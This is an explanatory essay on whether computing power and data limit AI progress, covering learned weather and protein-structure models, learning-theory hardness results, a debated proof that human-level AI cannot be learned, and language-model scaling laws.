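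The evidence for the two-week limit therefore still comes mainly from physics-based models, and a learned model that doesn't reproduce the butterfly effect is a poor test of it. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that physics-based models have flaws too, so a learned model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong. But nobody has yet used a learned model to make real forecasts of daily weather a month ahead.

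### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which usually folds into a particular shape. Thompson and colleagues cite an early estimate that a moderate-sized protein might have 10³⁰⁰ possible configurations. Computer scientists proved in 1998 that predicting the fold is NP-hard even in a simplified model. In this model the chain lies on a grid, each amino acid either attracts or repels water, and the task is to find the fold that brings the most water-repelling ones together. Naam also counted some cases of protein folding as exponentially hard.

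Cells nevertheless fold many proteins in seconds or less, without trying every configuration. Evolution has favoured chains that fold reliably, since a protein stuck in the wrong shape is often useless or harmful. Natural proteins are therefore a very unusual sample of all possible chains, and we can infer little about them from the hardness proof, which concerns the worst chains.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 took advantage of this. In 2020 it achieved a median score of about 92 out of 100 in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. One of its main inputs is a comparison of the protein with its relatives in other species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other.

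AlphaFold also depended on decades of laboratory work. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures from a public archive that scientists had been filling since 1971. Many had taken months or years to determine.

AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape of a protein but not the path by which it folds. It typically gives one static structure, although many proteins work by switching between several. It is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, and it often misses the effect of changing a single amino acid. When DeepMind applied it to nearly all human proteins in 2021, it produced confident predictions for 58% of the amino acids. Many of the others probably belong to stretches with no fixed shape, which no single structure could describe correctly. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins combine with DNA and small molecules such as drugs, but its predictions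 are still mostly static.

### What computing power bought in five fields

Thorstad cited Thompson and colleagues as evidence that exponentially better hardware brings only linear gains. They collected records from chess, Go, NOAA's temperature forecasts, CASP and the oil company BP's offshore exploration, and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The table shows the improvement associated with each tenfold increase in computing power.

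| Field | Improvement per tenfold increase in computing power | Share of variation the line explains |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature three days ahead | error 0.33 °F smaller | 94% |
| Protein structure | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| BP's offshore drilling | success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% |

Some of the evidence is thin. The protein line is based on five data points, because almost none of the roughly 200 CASP papers reviewed reported computing power. The drilling result comes from one company and excludes the general trend of wells becoming harder to find.

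The lines also don't show how much of the improvement came from computing power alone. Algorithms got better over the same years, so some of the improvement that the lines attribute to computing power came from better algorithms. Thompson and colleagues mention a study which found that a modern chess program could have matched Kasparov on a single 1994 computer, years before IBM's Deep Blue did so with far more computing power. They answer that engineers in these fields have run experiments showing that more computing power does improve results. Those experiments are good evidence that computing power helps, but they don't establish how much.

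The exponential relation is also less certain than it looks. Thompson and colleagues fitted power laws to the same data, and these explain a similar share of the variation, 92% for three-day temperatures and 63% for Go. For temperatures, both relations imply that halving the 1972 error of 5.8 degrees takes several hundred million times the computing power. Halving it again, to about 1.45 degrees, takes another 300 million times the computing power under the power law but only about 25,000 times under the exponential relation. The exponential relation is therefore the more optimistic one here, even though exponential growth for linear gains sounds worse. It can't hold for long, since it eventually predicts an error of zero.

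Learned weather models departed from both curves by using a different method, so a trend fitted to one generation of methods is a poor guide to the next. Other fields may not have a similar shortcut.

### Which details matter for a decision

A town council can decide whether to salt the roads tonight without knowing where each cloud will be. If salting costs £1,000 and an icy night without salt costs £10,000 in accidents, salting is worthwhile whenever the probability of ice is above 10%. A forecast of 30% is good enough even if the true probability is 50%, because the council would salt the roads either way. To order salt for the whole winter, the council needs to know only the usual number of icy nights and a margin for bad years, which it can estimate months ahead despite the butterfly effect.

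A model that predicts a few well-chosen quantities can therefore use far less computation than a simulation of everything, and sometimes be more accurate. Many physics-based weather models leave out sound waves, which take a lot of computation to simulate and hardly affect the weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the small, fast motions missing from learned models' training data can also be dropped when predicting large-scale weather a few days ahead, but that they matter a lot for other questions. Learned models are weakest at predicting how severe a record-breaking storm will be, which an official needs to know when deciding whether to evacuate a town.

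A model's developer has to decide what to leave out before knowing every question people will ask. Hassanzadeh and colleagues worry most about long-term climate models, which developers often train on daily averages or coarse maps. They cite work on simplified systems in which learned models with missing variables could not reproduce the system's response to an outside push. A climate model with that flaw could match decades of past weather and still mispredict the effect of more carbon dioxide.

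## Why is learning hard in theory and often feasible in practice?

AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures, and the weather models from about 40 years of records. These are tiny samples of the shapes a protein might take and the states the atmosphere might be in. Learning theory gives little reason to expect such samples to be enough. Some patterns require more examples than anyone could collect. For others, a few dozen examples contain all the necessary information, but extracting it seems to take exponentially growing computation.

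### Too few examples

Suppose a learner must predict a quantity that depends on d variables, each between 0 and 1, with every prediction off by less than 0.1. The only assumption is that the quantity changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. Dividing each variable's range into ten equal steps gives 10ᵈ cells. Within each cell, the quantity could rise from zero at the edges to 0.1 at the centre, or fall to −0.1. An example from one cell gives no information about the others, and in a cell without an example any guess could be off by 0.1 or more. The learner therefore needs an example in every cell.

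Learning an otherwise unrestricted function of d variables to within an error ε takes on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ examples, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. With 20 variables and an error of 0.1, that means 10²⁰ examples, which would take about three million years to collect at a million per second. A faster computer or a better algorithm doesn't remove the need for these examples, because a much smaller dataset doesn't contain enough information to determine the function that accurately.

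Extra smoothness reduces the number of examples needed. If the slope also changes gradually, and the slope of the slope, and so on for s levels, the exponent falls from d, the number of variables, to d/s. With 20 variables and s = 10, a hundred examples might be enough, ignoring constant factors that can be large. But for any fixed s, the number of examples still grows exponentially with d.

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) applies this to ImageNet, a standard collection of about ten million labelled photographs. ImageNet's effective dimension is about 50, so by the paper's estimate an unrestricted task would need at least 10²⁰ examples. Neural networks learned to label the photographs from far fewer, so the task can't be unrestricted.

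### No free lunch

According to the "no free lunch" theorem, if there are no restrictions on how inputs can be labelled, no learning method beats guessing on inputs it hasn't seen, averaged over all possible labellings. For example, there are eight strings of three bits, and 256 ways to label them all "yes" or "no". After a learner has seen the labels of seven strings, the eighth could still have either label. If all 256 labellings are equally likely, any guess has a 50% chance of being right.

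Every successful learner therefore needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some explanations of the data over others. The result doesn't rule out a single learner that does well at most of the tasks people care about, because the average gives every conceivable world equal weight, and in nearly all of them the labels have no pattern.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes this argument using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how much pattern a string contains by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Fewer than one string in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs. Yet an ordinary file of English text shrinks by more than half when you zip it. If real data are nearly always among the rare compressible strings, a single preference for simple explanations can work for many different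 tasks.

A short program can be very hard to find from its output. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every output, and a cipher's output looks like noise even though the program is short.

### Enough examples, too much computation

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a network of three artificial neurons, two of which feed the third, is NP-hard. The task is to decide whether any setting of the parameters reproduces a given list of labelled examples exactly. As with the travelling salesman, the proof concerns finding a perfect answer for the hardest lists. Blum and Rivest also described a case where a more powerful network is easier to train. Today's developers do something similar when they use far more parameters than the smallest adequate network needs.

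In 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples, if certain public-key ciphers are secure. In a public-key cipher, anybody can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore make as many training examples as she likes by encrypting her own messages and pairing each result with the original. If an efficient learner could use these examples to decrypt new messages even somewhat better than chance, it would break the cipher. Yet the decryption rule is short, and a computer with the secret key can apply it in a fraction of a second. The result holds whatever form the learner's answer takes, so a more powerful network doesn't avoid it.

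Parity is a simpler example, and it lets us consider the data a learner needs separately from the computation. Somebody secretly picks some of the positions in a string of 30 bits. The label of any string is "odd" or "even", depending on how many 1s it has in those positions. There are about a billion possible choices, but each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 40 examples nearly always leave only the right one. A learner that knows the labels follow this kind of rule can also find the positions quickly. Each example gives it an equation, and the school method for simultaneous equations solves them in tens of thousands of steps.

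Neural networks learn differently. In gradient descent, the usual training method, a computer calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the error, then adjusts all the parameters to reduce it. This works when partly right answers have smaller errors than wrong ones, which isn't the case with parity. A guess that is right about 29 positions and wrong about one agrees with the true label on exactly half of all strings, which is no better than random guessing.

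*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) proves that the gradient hardly depends on which positions are secret. Its variance across the possible choices shrinks at least as fast as 1/2ᵈ for strings of d bits, so the useful part of the gradient is at most about 1/2^(d/2) of its possible size. For 30 bits that is one part in 33,000, and for 100 bits it is about as small as the rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic. A method that works with approximate gradients therefore needs exponentially many steps, however large the network. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) reports experiments in which a network with several layers did no better than guessing once the strings reached 30 bits.

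*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that gradient descent can nevertheless learn parities in polynomial time if it uses small batches of examples and starts from carefully constructed parameters that don't depend on the secret positions. But those parameters in effect program the network to run another learning algorithm, and nobody trains networks that way in practice. If one label in ten is wrong, the school method fails too, since a single false equation can spoil the solution. About a hundred examples would usually still identify the positions in a 30-bit string, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding them in long strings.

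### Data near a surface

Real data differ from these bad cases in several ways. A camera filming a robot arm with two joints may record a million pixels per picture, but the two joint angles determine every picture. The pictures all lie on a two-dimensional surface within the million-dimensional space of possible images. The number of examples a learner needs then depends on the dimension of that surface, provided the learner can find the surface.

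For photographs in general, this doesn't reduce the dimension enough. ImageNet's 50 dimensions are already the dimension of the surface, not the number of pixels. By the formula above, learning to within 0.1 from ten million examples would take a function smooth to about seven levels, and Cagnetta and colleagues consider the necessary smoothness unrealistic. They add that older methods without deep networks can exploit a smooth surface just as well, so the surface can't explain why deep networks do so much better. In *Position*, a paper on what a theory of deep learning has to include, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) also note that nobody knows whether a learner can efficiently find such surfaces in complex data.

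### Functions built from small parts

The winner of a knockout tournament with eight players depends on all eight, but each match involves only two. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, study functions built in the same way, where each step combines two earlier results. They compare a shallow network, which has one layer of units between input and output, with a deep network whose layers follow the rounds of the tournament. Leaving aside constant factors, the units needed to represent such a function of n variables to within an error ε are

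shallow: ε^(−n/m)

deep: (n − 1) × ε^(−2/m)

where m is the number of levels of smoothness. With m = 1, ε = 0.1 and eight variables, the shallow network needs 100 million units and the deep one 700. With 20 variables, the figures are 10²⁰ and 1,900. The exponent in the deep case is 2 because no match has more than two players.

Danhofer and colleagues, who include Poggio, prove that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time has this kind of structure, with a small fixed number of inputs to each part. This fits the way computers build every calculation out of tiny logic gates. The theorem about deep networks is therefore extremely general, but this weakens it as an explanation of learning, because it also covers decryption and parity. A small deep network can compute the parity of 30 bits by checking whether the bits in each pair differ, then repeating this on the results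 until one bit remains. Yet ordinary training doesn't find that network. The formulas above give the number of units a network needs, not the number of training examples, and Danhofer and colleagues agree that a function isn't guaranteed to be easy to learn just because a small network can represent it.

### Help from physics

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, argue that the laws of physics produce unusually simple data. One of their examples is a microphone recording air pressure at successive moments. Suppose a model assigns a probability to every possible recording of 1,000 pressures. If the logarithm of that probability is a polynomial of degree two, the model has 501,501 adjustable numbers. If only neighbouring moments influence each other directly, it has about 2,000. If the same rule also applies at every moment, it has three.

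Physicists often find this combination in nature. The polynomials in their basic equations typically have degrees from 2 to 4, objects directly affect only what is close to them, and the same laws hold everywhere. Lin and colleagues also stress that natural structures form in stages, from particles to atoms to molecules to cells, and that each stage is simple to describe. They acknowledge that the argument has limits, since data from a simple process can look very complicated when some of the variables are missing, and cryptographers deliberately produce data with no visible pattern.

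A simple law can also have consequences that take a lot of computation to work out, as the equation for interacting electrons does. Like the tournament theorem, the argument from physics concerns what a network can represent, and doesn't explain how the network learns it. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) makes this objection to Lin and colleagues, arguing that even if the useful functions are a tiny fraction of all functions, the more interesting question is how networks find them.

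### Counting examples in a hierarchy

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues studied that question with an artificial language they call the random hierarchy model. A string starts as a topic, which the computer replaces with one of m phrases, each two symbols long. It then replaces each symbol with one of m lower-level phrases, and so on for L rounds. Phrases that can replace the same symbol are synonyms, and no phrase can replace more than one symbol. The network is trained only on the final strings and their topics, and must predict the topic of a new string.

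A deep network needed about (number of topics) × mᴸ examples. A shallow network needed a large share of all the strings the language can produce. Here are the numbers for eight topics, eight symbols and eight synonyms per symbol:

| Rounds | Length of string | Examples for a deep network | Possible strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 281 trillion |

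Each extra round multiplies the examples for the deep network by eight, so they grow exponentially with the number of rounds. But each round also doubles the length of the string, so they grow only as the cube of the length. For the shallow network the growth is exponential in the length as well. (The shallow networks in the main test faced only two rounds, since longer strings quickly become impractical for them.)

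The deep networks managed this by recognising synonyms. Two phrases that stand for the same symbol appear equally often with each topic. A network that has seen enough strings to distinguish these frequencies from chance can treat both phrases as that symbol, which halves the length of the string. It can then repeat the process on the shorter string. The number of examples needed to detect the frequencies matched the number the networks needed to learn the task.

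To test this explanation, the researchers chose rules under which every phrase turns up equally often with every topic. The language was still a hierarchy and the networks still had the right number of layers, but they did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. Parity is the smallest case of this altered language. A hierarchy therefore helps only if the parts give some clue to the whole. A safe offers no such clue, because it stays locked until every digit is correct.

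Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) have since proved that a deep network can learn such languages from roughly mᴸ examples (*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*). Unlike a typical language model, their network is given the phrase lengths in advance and trained one layer at a time. The proof also assumes that the parts give some information about the label. It is still a conjecture that shallow networks need exponentially many examples.

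It is harder to establish whether real data resemble these languages. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the 2023 paper assumes three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms. The formula then gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is roughly how many modern networks need. But the researchers chose those values because they seemed reasonable, without measuring them in the photographs, and the number networks need could easily fall within such a wide range by chance.

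### A test on real text

The evidence for language is better. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) used two measurements of text to predict how quickly language models would improve with more of it. The first is how fast the correlation between two tokens (words or pieces of words) fades with the distance between them. The second is how fast uncertainty about the next token falls with more preceding text.

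The argument again compares a signal with noise. The correlation between tokens n apart is proportional to n^(−β), and the noise in correlations measured from a sample of P tokens is proportional to 1/√P. The two are equal at a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)), and a model trained on the sample can't use anything further back. With n tokens of context, the uncertainty that more context could remove is proportional to n^(−γ), so the model's error above its lowest possible value should fall as P^(−γ/(2β)).

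In a collection of short stories written by AI, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. In Wikipedia articles, γ was 0.265 and β was 0.94, which gives 0.141. Both predictions fit the errors of models the researchers trained from scratch, without any adjustment. On the stories, ten times as much text extends the usable context about 3.7-fold and reduces the error above the floor by about 35%.

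This is far better than memorisation. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a table listing every word sequence and what follows it would need a thousand times as much text for each extra word of context. The text required grows exponentially with context length for the table, but only polynomially for the network. The formula works only if the network quickly learns to use all the context within its range, and the researchers found that their network did, at least over short distances.

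But the usable context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, about a sentence or two, while commercial models take in more than 100,000. The method also relies on correlations between pairs of tokens, so it tests the dependencies that are easiest to learn. A dependency that appears only across many distant words taken together would be closer to parity.

### Skills that leave no clues

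These results explain how networks can learn some high-dimensional tasks from a practical number of examples, but they don't establish that everything people can do has the same structure. When a network learns to label photographs or continue a story, that is good evidence about those tasks but much weaker evidence about running a laboratory.

People fail at many of the same tasks, so the failures don't settle the matter either. Nobody learns to break a modern cipher by looking at encrypted messages, for example. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) responds to a claimed proof that learning human-like AI from data is intractable. He points out that nobody has shown that such unlearnable functions arise naturally in human behaviour. He compares the proof's mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because logic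 puzzles in general are NP-hard. A puzzle is easy, for instance, if each of its conditions involves only two variables.

People can, however, carry out calculations whose results would be unlearnable from the inputs and outputs alone, such as encrypting a message by hand. Guerzhoy suggests that the learning problem may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps. In the parity problem, if each training example shows a running tally, "odd" or "even" after every bit, the network only has to learn whether each bit changes the tally, and it gets feedback at every position.

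Danhofer and colleagues prove more generally that a learner can acquire any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, if it gets training examples for each of the small parts. They conjecture that this is why language models reason better when they write out their steps, and that ordinary text teaches reasoning because it contains so many worked steps. It is not known how many steps the data must include. A system that recognises a puzzle as a parity can also do without such data by writing a program to solve the equations, as a person would.

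It is less clear that learning is feasible for skills with few written steps and little reward for being partly right. Mathematicians publish their proofs, but usually not the months of failed attempts from which they learned which approach to try. A scientist choosing between twenty research projects may wait years to find out whether the choice was good, and even then learns little about the other nineteen. People do acquire this kind of judgement from far less data than a language model sees, so it can't be as hard to learn as a cipher. But nobody has measured whether it has enough of the structure that gradient descent relies on.

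## Has anyone proved that human-level AI cannot be learned from data?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have done so. In this peer-reviewed paper, six researchers from cognitive science, computer science and philosophy say they "formally prove" that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, and their proof allows for the possibility that all of it is fast. Their claim is about how hard it is to find a program that behaves like a person, not how hard it is to run one, so the existence of people doesn't refute it. (Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, also argue that general AI is mathematically impossible, but on the separate ground that people are complex systems whose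 behaviour no model can capture.)

### An engineer with perfect data

The argument involves an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build an AI from examples of what people do. Each example pairs a situation with a behaviour, such as a question with an answer, both written as strings of bits. Ingenia draws the examples from a distribution D, which gives the probability of every pair. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

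The result has to be a program of at most K bits, where K stands for the memory available. It doesn't have to imitate people well. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the ones that a person might show in situation s. A program that picks behaviours at random is right with probability |Bₛ|/|B|, and Ingenia's program A only has to do slightly better:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

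Here n is the length of the situation in bits. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For example, if people might show 4 of 16 possible behaviours, a random guess is right 25% of the time. With 100-bit situations and a margin of 1/n², the program has to be right at least 25.01% of the time. Ingenia may also fail on most attempts, as long as its probability of success doesn't shrink too fast as n grows.

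The paper calls this task AI-by-Learning. Its Ingenia theorem states that the task is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in polynomial time. The proof relies on the usual assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast general method, even one that makes random choices.

### How the proof works

The proof starts from a different problem, which the authors call Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer can draw pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. It also receives a size limit k and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some fast program of at most k bits always predicts y correctly from x, or no program of that size, fast or slow, is right with a probability above

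1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ))

where δ is a constant between 0 and 1. With δ = ½ and n = 10,000, the second term is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so such a program is practically guessing. The computer has to work out which of the two is true.

Telling perfection from guesswork sounds easy, but Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that it is NP-hard.

Van Rooij and colleagues then argue that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Their procedure treats each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, sets K equal to k, and runs the method on the pairs. It then tests the resulting program on fresh pairs, repeats these steps many times, and keeps the best program.

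If a perfect program exists, the method must sometimes find one that beats chance. Even if it succeeds only once in a hundred runs, the probability that a thousand runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. If no program of the permitted size beats chance, the method can never produce one. So we can use the test scores to tell which case is true in polynomial time. Hirahara's result implies that no computer can do this, so the fast method can't exist.

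### From the theorem to "decoys"

The authors conclude that AI-by-Learning may be feasible for very simple situations, but that situations as complex as those people deal with would require astronomical amounts of time and numbers of examples. They think the real task is at least this hard, because real engineers have messier data and want programs that do far better than chance. On this view, any AI that engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems human in casual tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. Building it one ability at a time wouldn't help, they argue, because anyone who could then combine the parts quickly would have solved the intractable problem.

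They expect readers to object that current AI systems are impressive, and they answer that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. This makes their claim hard to check, because every failure of an AI is taken as support for the claim and every success is blamed on the test.

Even taken at face value, the theorem shows less than the word "astronomical" suggests. It rules out polynomial growth in n, the length of the situation, but gives no figure for any particular n. NP-hardness is also compatible with growth between polynomial and exponential, such as n^(log n). The obstacle is computing time rather than a shortage of examples, because in Hirahara's problem a number of examples proportional to the size limit contains enough information to settle the question.

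### Whose behaviour is it?

A more serious problem, which Guerzhoy points out in his rebuttal, is that the meaning of D changes. In the description of Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. That distribution may have nothing to do with people, so a method that learns human behaviour could fail on it. The method then wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

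By analogy, a machine that could learn every conceivable language from examples could also learn to read encrypted messages, so such a machine probably doesn't exist. This doesn't rule out a machine that learns French, because learning French doesn't require breaking ciphers.

According to Guerzhoy, the paper's appendix requires the learning method to work "regardless of the distribution". The proof can succeed with that requirement, but the theorem then means only that some functions are easy to compute and infeasible to learn, which theorists have known since the 1980s.

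He also shows that the argument as it stands leads to a false conclusion. Nothing in the proof depends on the behaviour being human, so we can replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet photographs" without changing the mathematics. The proof would then show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, although neural networks have been doing it since 2012. The same substitution works for deciding whether the average brightness of an image is above or below the middle of the scale, which is easy to learn for images of any size. This second example answers a possible objection that ImageNet is a fixed collection, while the theorem is about what happens as situations get longer.

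The claim of a lower bound fails for the same reason. Perfect data and a low bar make Ingenia's task easier, but the proof also requires a method that works for every D, which makes the task harder.

The hardness result also depends on the size limit K. When a perfect program exists in Hirahara's problem, it computes a parity, like the one with secret positions in a string of 30 bits. He notes that solving simultaneous equations is enough to find a rule that fits the examples, but deciding whether a short program can express the rule is hard. Writing down a parity on strings of 1,000 bits takes about 1,000 bits, one for each position, so the problem is hard only when the limit is lower than that. With a little more memory, an engineer could learn the rule quickly.

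Van Rooij and colleagues anticipate that Ingenia might buy more memory, and reply that this only replaces K with a larger K. The theorem does cover every K, but the extra memory makes the particular task that was hard easy. They could close this gap by basing the proof on ciphers, which are hard to learn however large the learner's program is, but they would still have to connect the ciphers to human behaviour.

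### Could somebody repair the proof?

A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of "human-like", which Guerzhoy considers one of three obstacles. The paper's definition is too weak because it makes the task trivially easy, at least for conversation. A person might answer almost any question with "Sorry, could you say that again?", so a program that always gives this answer would beat chance by a wide margin and, by the paper's standard, would have learned to converse like a human.

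The proof does restrict D in one way, to distributions from which a computer can draw examples in polynomial time. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij has defended the proof on this ground. The restriction is sensible, because human behaviour probably meets it if human thought is a fast computation. It also excludes distributions that no computer could produce. But it still allows encrypted messages and strings of gibberish that no person would utter, since a computer can produce these quickly. Human behaviour could belong to the same class as some unlearnable distributions and still be learnable. Guerzhoy says that a proof that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary would be highly interesting, but the paper doesn't contain one.

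Another possible repair is to find some part of human behaviour that no method could learn, such as encryption by hand. But anyone can construct such a case artificially. If the sender uses a one-time pad, a list of random digits used only once, nobody can predict the result without the pad, but only because the pad is missing from the data. Guerzhoy argues that the unlearnable part would have to be interesting in its own right. He also doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. They may mostly use well-known ones, and if the training data include code for those, the learning problem is probably tractable.

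Guerzhoy's remaining obstacle to such a proof is inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learning system's design. Convolutional networks check every part of a picture for the same small patterns, which makes them easy to train on photographs, where such patterns recur. Some other design might suit human behaviour equally well. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never find such a design, but nobody has proved that none exists.

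### The argument since 2024

Guerzhoy released his rebuttal in November 2024. His *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) lists it as published in 2026 by *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper. Van Rooij and her colleagues do not appear to have published a formal reply.

In February 2024, before the paper came out in a journal, the Dutch online journal Neerlandistiek (2024) described the theorem more cautiously in a report on a talk by van Rooij. It said that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This wording leaves open whether suitable assumptions would make the task feasible, but it doesn't mention assumptions about the data, which are the ones Guerzhoy finds missing.

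Van Rooij and Guest restated their conclusion for psychologists in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* in June 2026. They argue that engineers build AI systems in months or years, not eons, so existing systems can't realistically have the general abilities that people have. In a table of mistakes to avoid, they again call AI systems decoys and say that they "cannot scale". These claims need a theorem about human behaviour that the 2024 paper doesn't supply.

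Their article also argues, independently of the theorem, that predicting behaviour is different from explaining it. In a news item from Radboud University, where van Rooij works, one of the authors compares AI models to tide tables, which people made long before they understood what causes tides. This is a fair warning to psychologists who treat a language model as a theory of the mind, but it doesn't limit what such a model can do, just as a sailor can safely rely on a tide table without knowing about the Moon's gravity.

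So nobody has proved either that human-level AI can be learned from data or that it can't. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that learning human behaviour is tractable, and he agrees with the authors that there is no proof that human-level AI is inevitable.

Guerzhoy does offer a reason to doubt that creating a human-level mind is intractable, which is that it has already happened on Earth. If human language arose through ordinary physical processes, and producing creatures capable of it is intractable if P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He thinks P = NP, an unpopular position, would be easier to believe. The argument counts against the idea that no physical process could produce a human-level mind in a feasible time. But evolution didn't learn from a list of human situations and behaviours, and what was feasible for it may be far beyond any company's budget.

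Guerzhoy also finds that a surprising number of other arguments against language models are about learning. His example is the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who in 2022 could be read as arguing that human-level language requires a world model, which language models lack. A large enough network could probably represent a world model, so the disagreement is about whether training on text would ever produce one.

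## What do scaling laws say a better model costs?

Researchers can measure how much a language model improves with more parameters, text or training compute. A scaling law is a curve fitted to such measurements. It estimates how much more of these resources a given improvement requires, but it describes only one way of building models and one kind of data, so it can't show what other methods might achieve.

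### From training runs to a formula

Researchers measure improvement as a fall in loss. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that did come next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and 2.30 if it was 10%. An average loss of 2 is roughly equivalent to choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

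To find a scaling law, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record the final loss of each, and fit a formula to the results. The usual one is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the fit supplies the other five numbers. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed this form and interpret E as the unpredictability of text itself. No model can be sure what comes after "For breakfast I had", so E is the irreducible part of the loss. The other two terms are the loss from having too few parameters and from training on too few tokens. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the formula also gives the lowest loss for any amount of compute.

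In the earlier *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They fitted the loss as a plain power law in each resource, with no E term. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, so doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. They expected the curves to flatten eventually but saw no sign of it.

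Hoffmann's team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered about 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and found that DeepMind's values fitted them badly. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, as the team later confirmed, and its paper had rounded the exponents too much. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37.

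### The price of halving the loss

Toby Ord's figure of a million times the compute for each halving of the loss comes from Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, since 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million. When the formula includes an irreducible loss E, only the loss above E can shrink. It falls as compute^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β), if developers divide compute optimally between parameters and data. DeepMind's original estimates of α and β give γ = 0.154, and the corrected ones give 0.178.

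Other fits imply different resource requirements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports an exponent of 0.093 for a modern design. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, extracted the data from OpenAI's chart for GPT-4 and got an exponent of 0.120.

| Fit | Compute exponent | Quantity halved | Compute needed |
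|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.050 | whole loss | 1,000,000 times |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 0.093 | loss above E | 1,700 times |
| GPT-4, from Ferbach and colleagues | 0.120 | loss above E | 320 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.154 | loss above E | 90 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | loss above E | 50 times |

The same training runs can yield very different exponents, depending on whether the formula includes E. Ferbach and colleagues note that a power law without E fits DeepMind's data with an exponent of about 0.05, close to Kaplan's. By the corrected formula, a model trained with 10²⁰ operations has a loss of about 2.55, of which only 0.74 is above E. One per cent more compute removes 0.178% of that 0.74, which is 0.05% of the whole loss.

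The smaller increase in compute also reduces the loss by less. DeepMind tested its formula by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula puts Chinchilla's loss at 1.97, only 0.16 above E. Fifty times the compute would halve that 0.16, lowering the whole loss by 4%. A power law with an exponent of 0.05 and no E predicts a fall of 18% for the same increase in compute. If the formula with E is right, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's whole loss, because the result would be below E.

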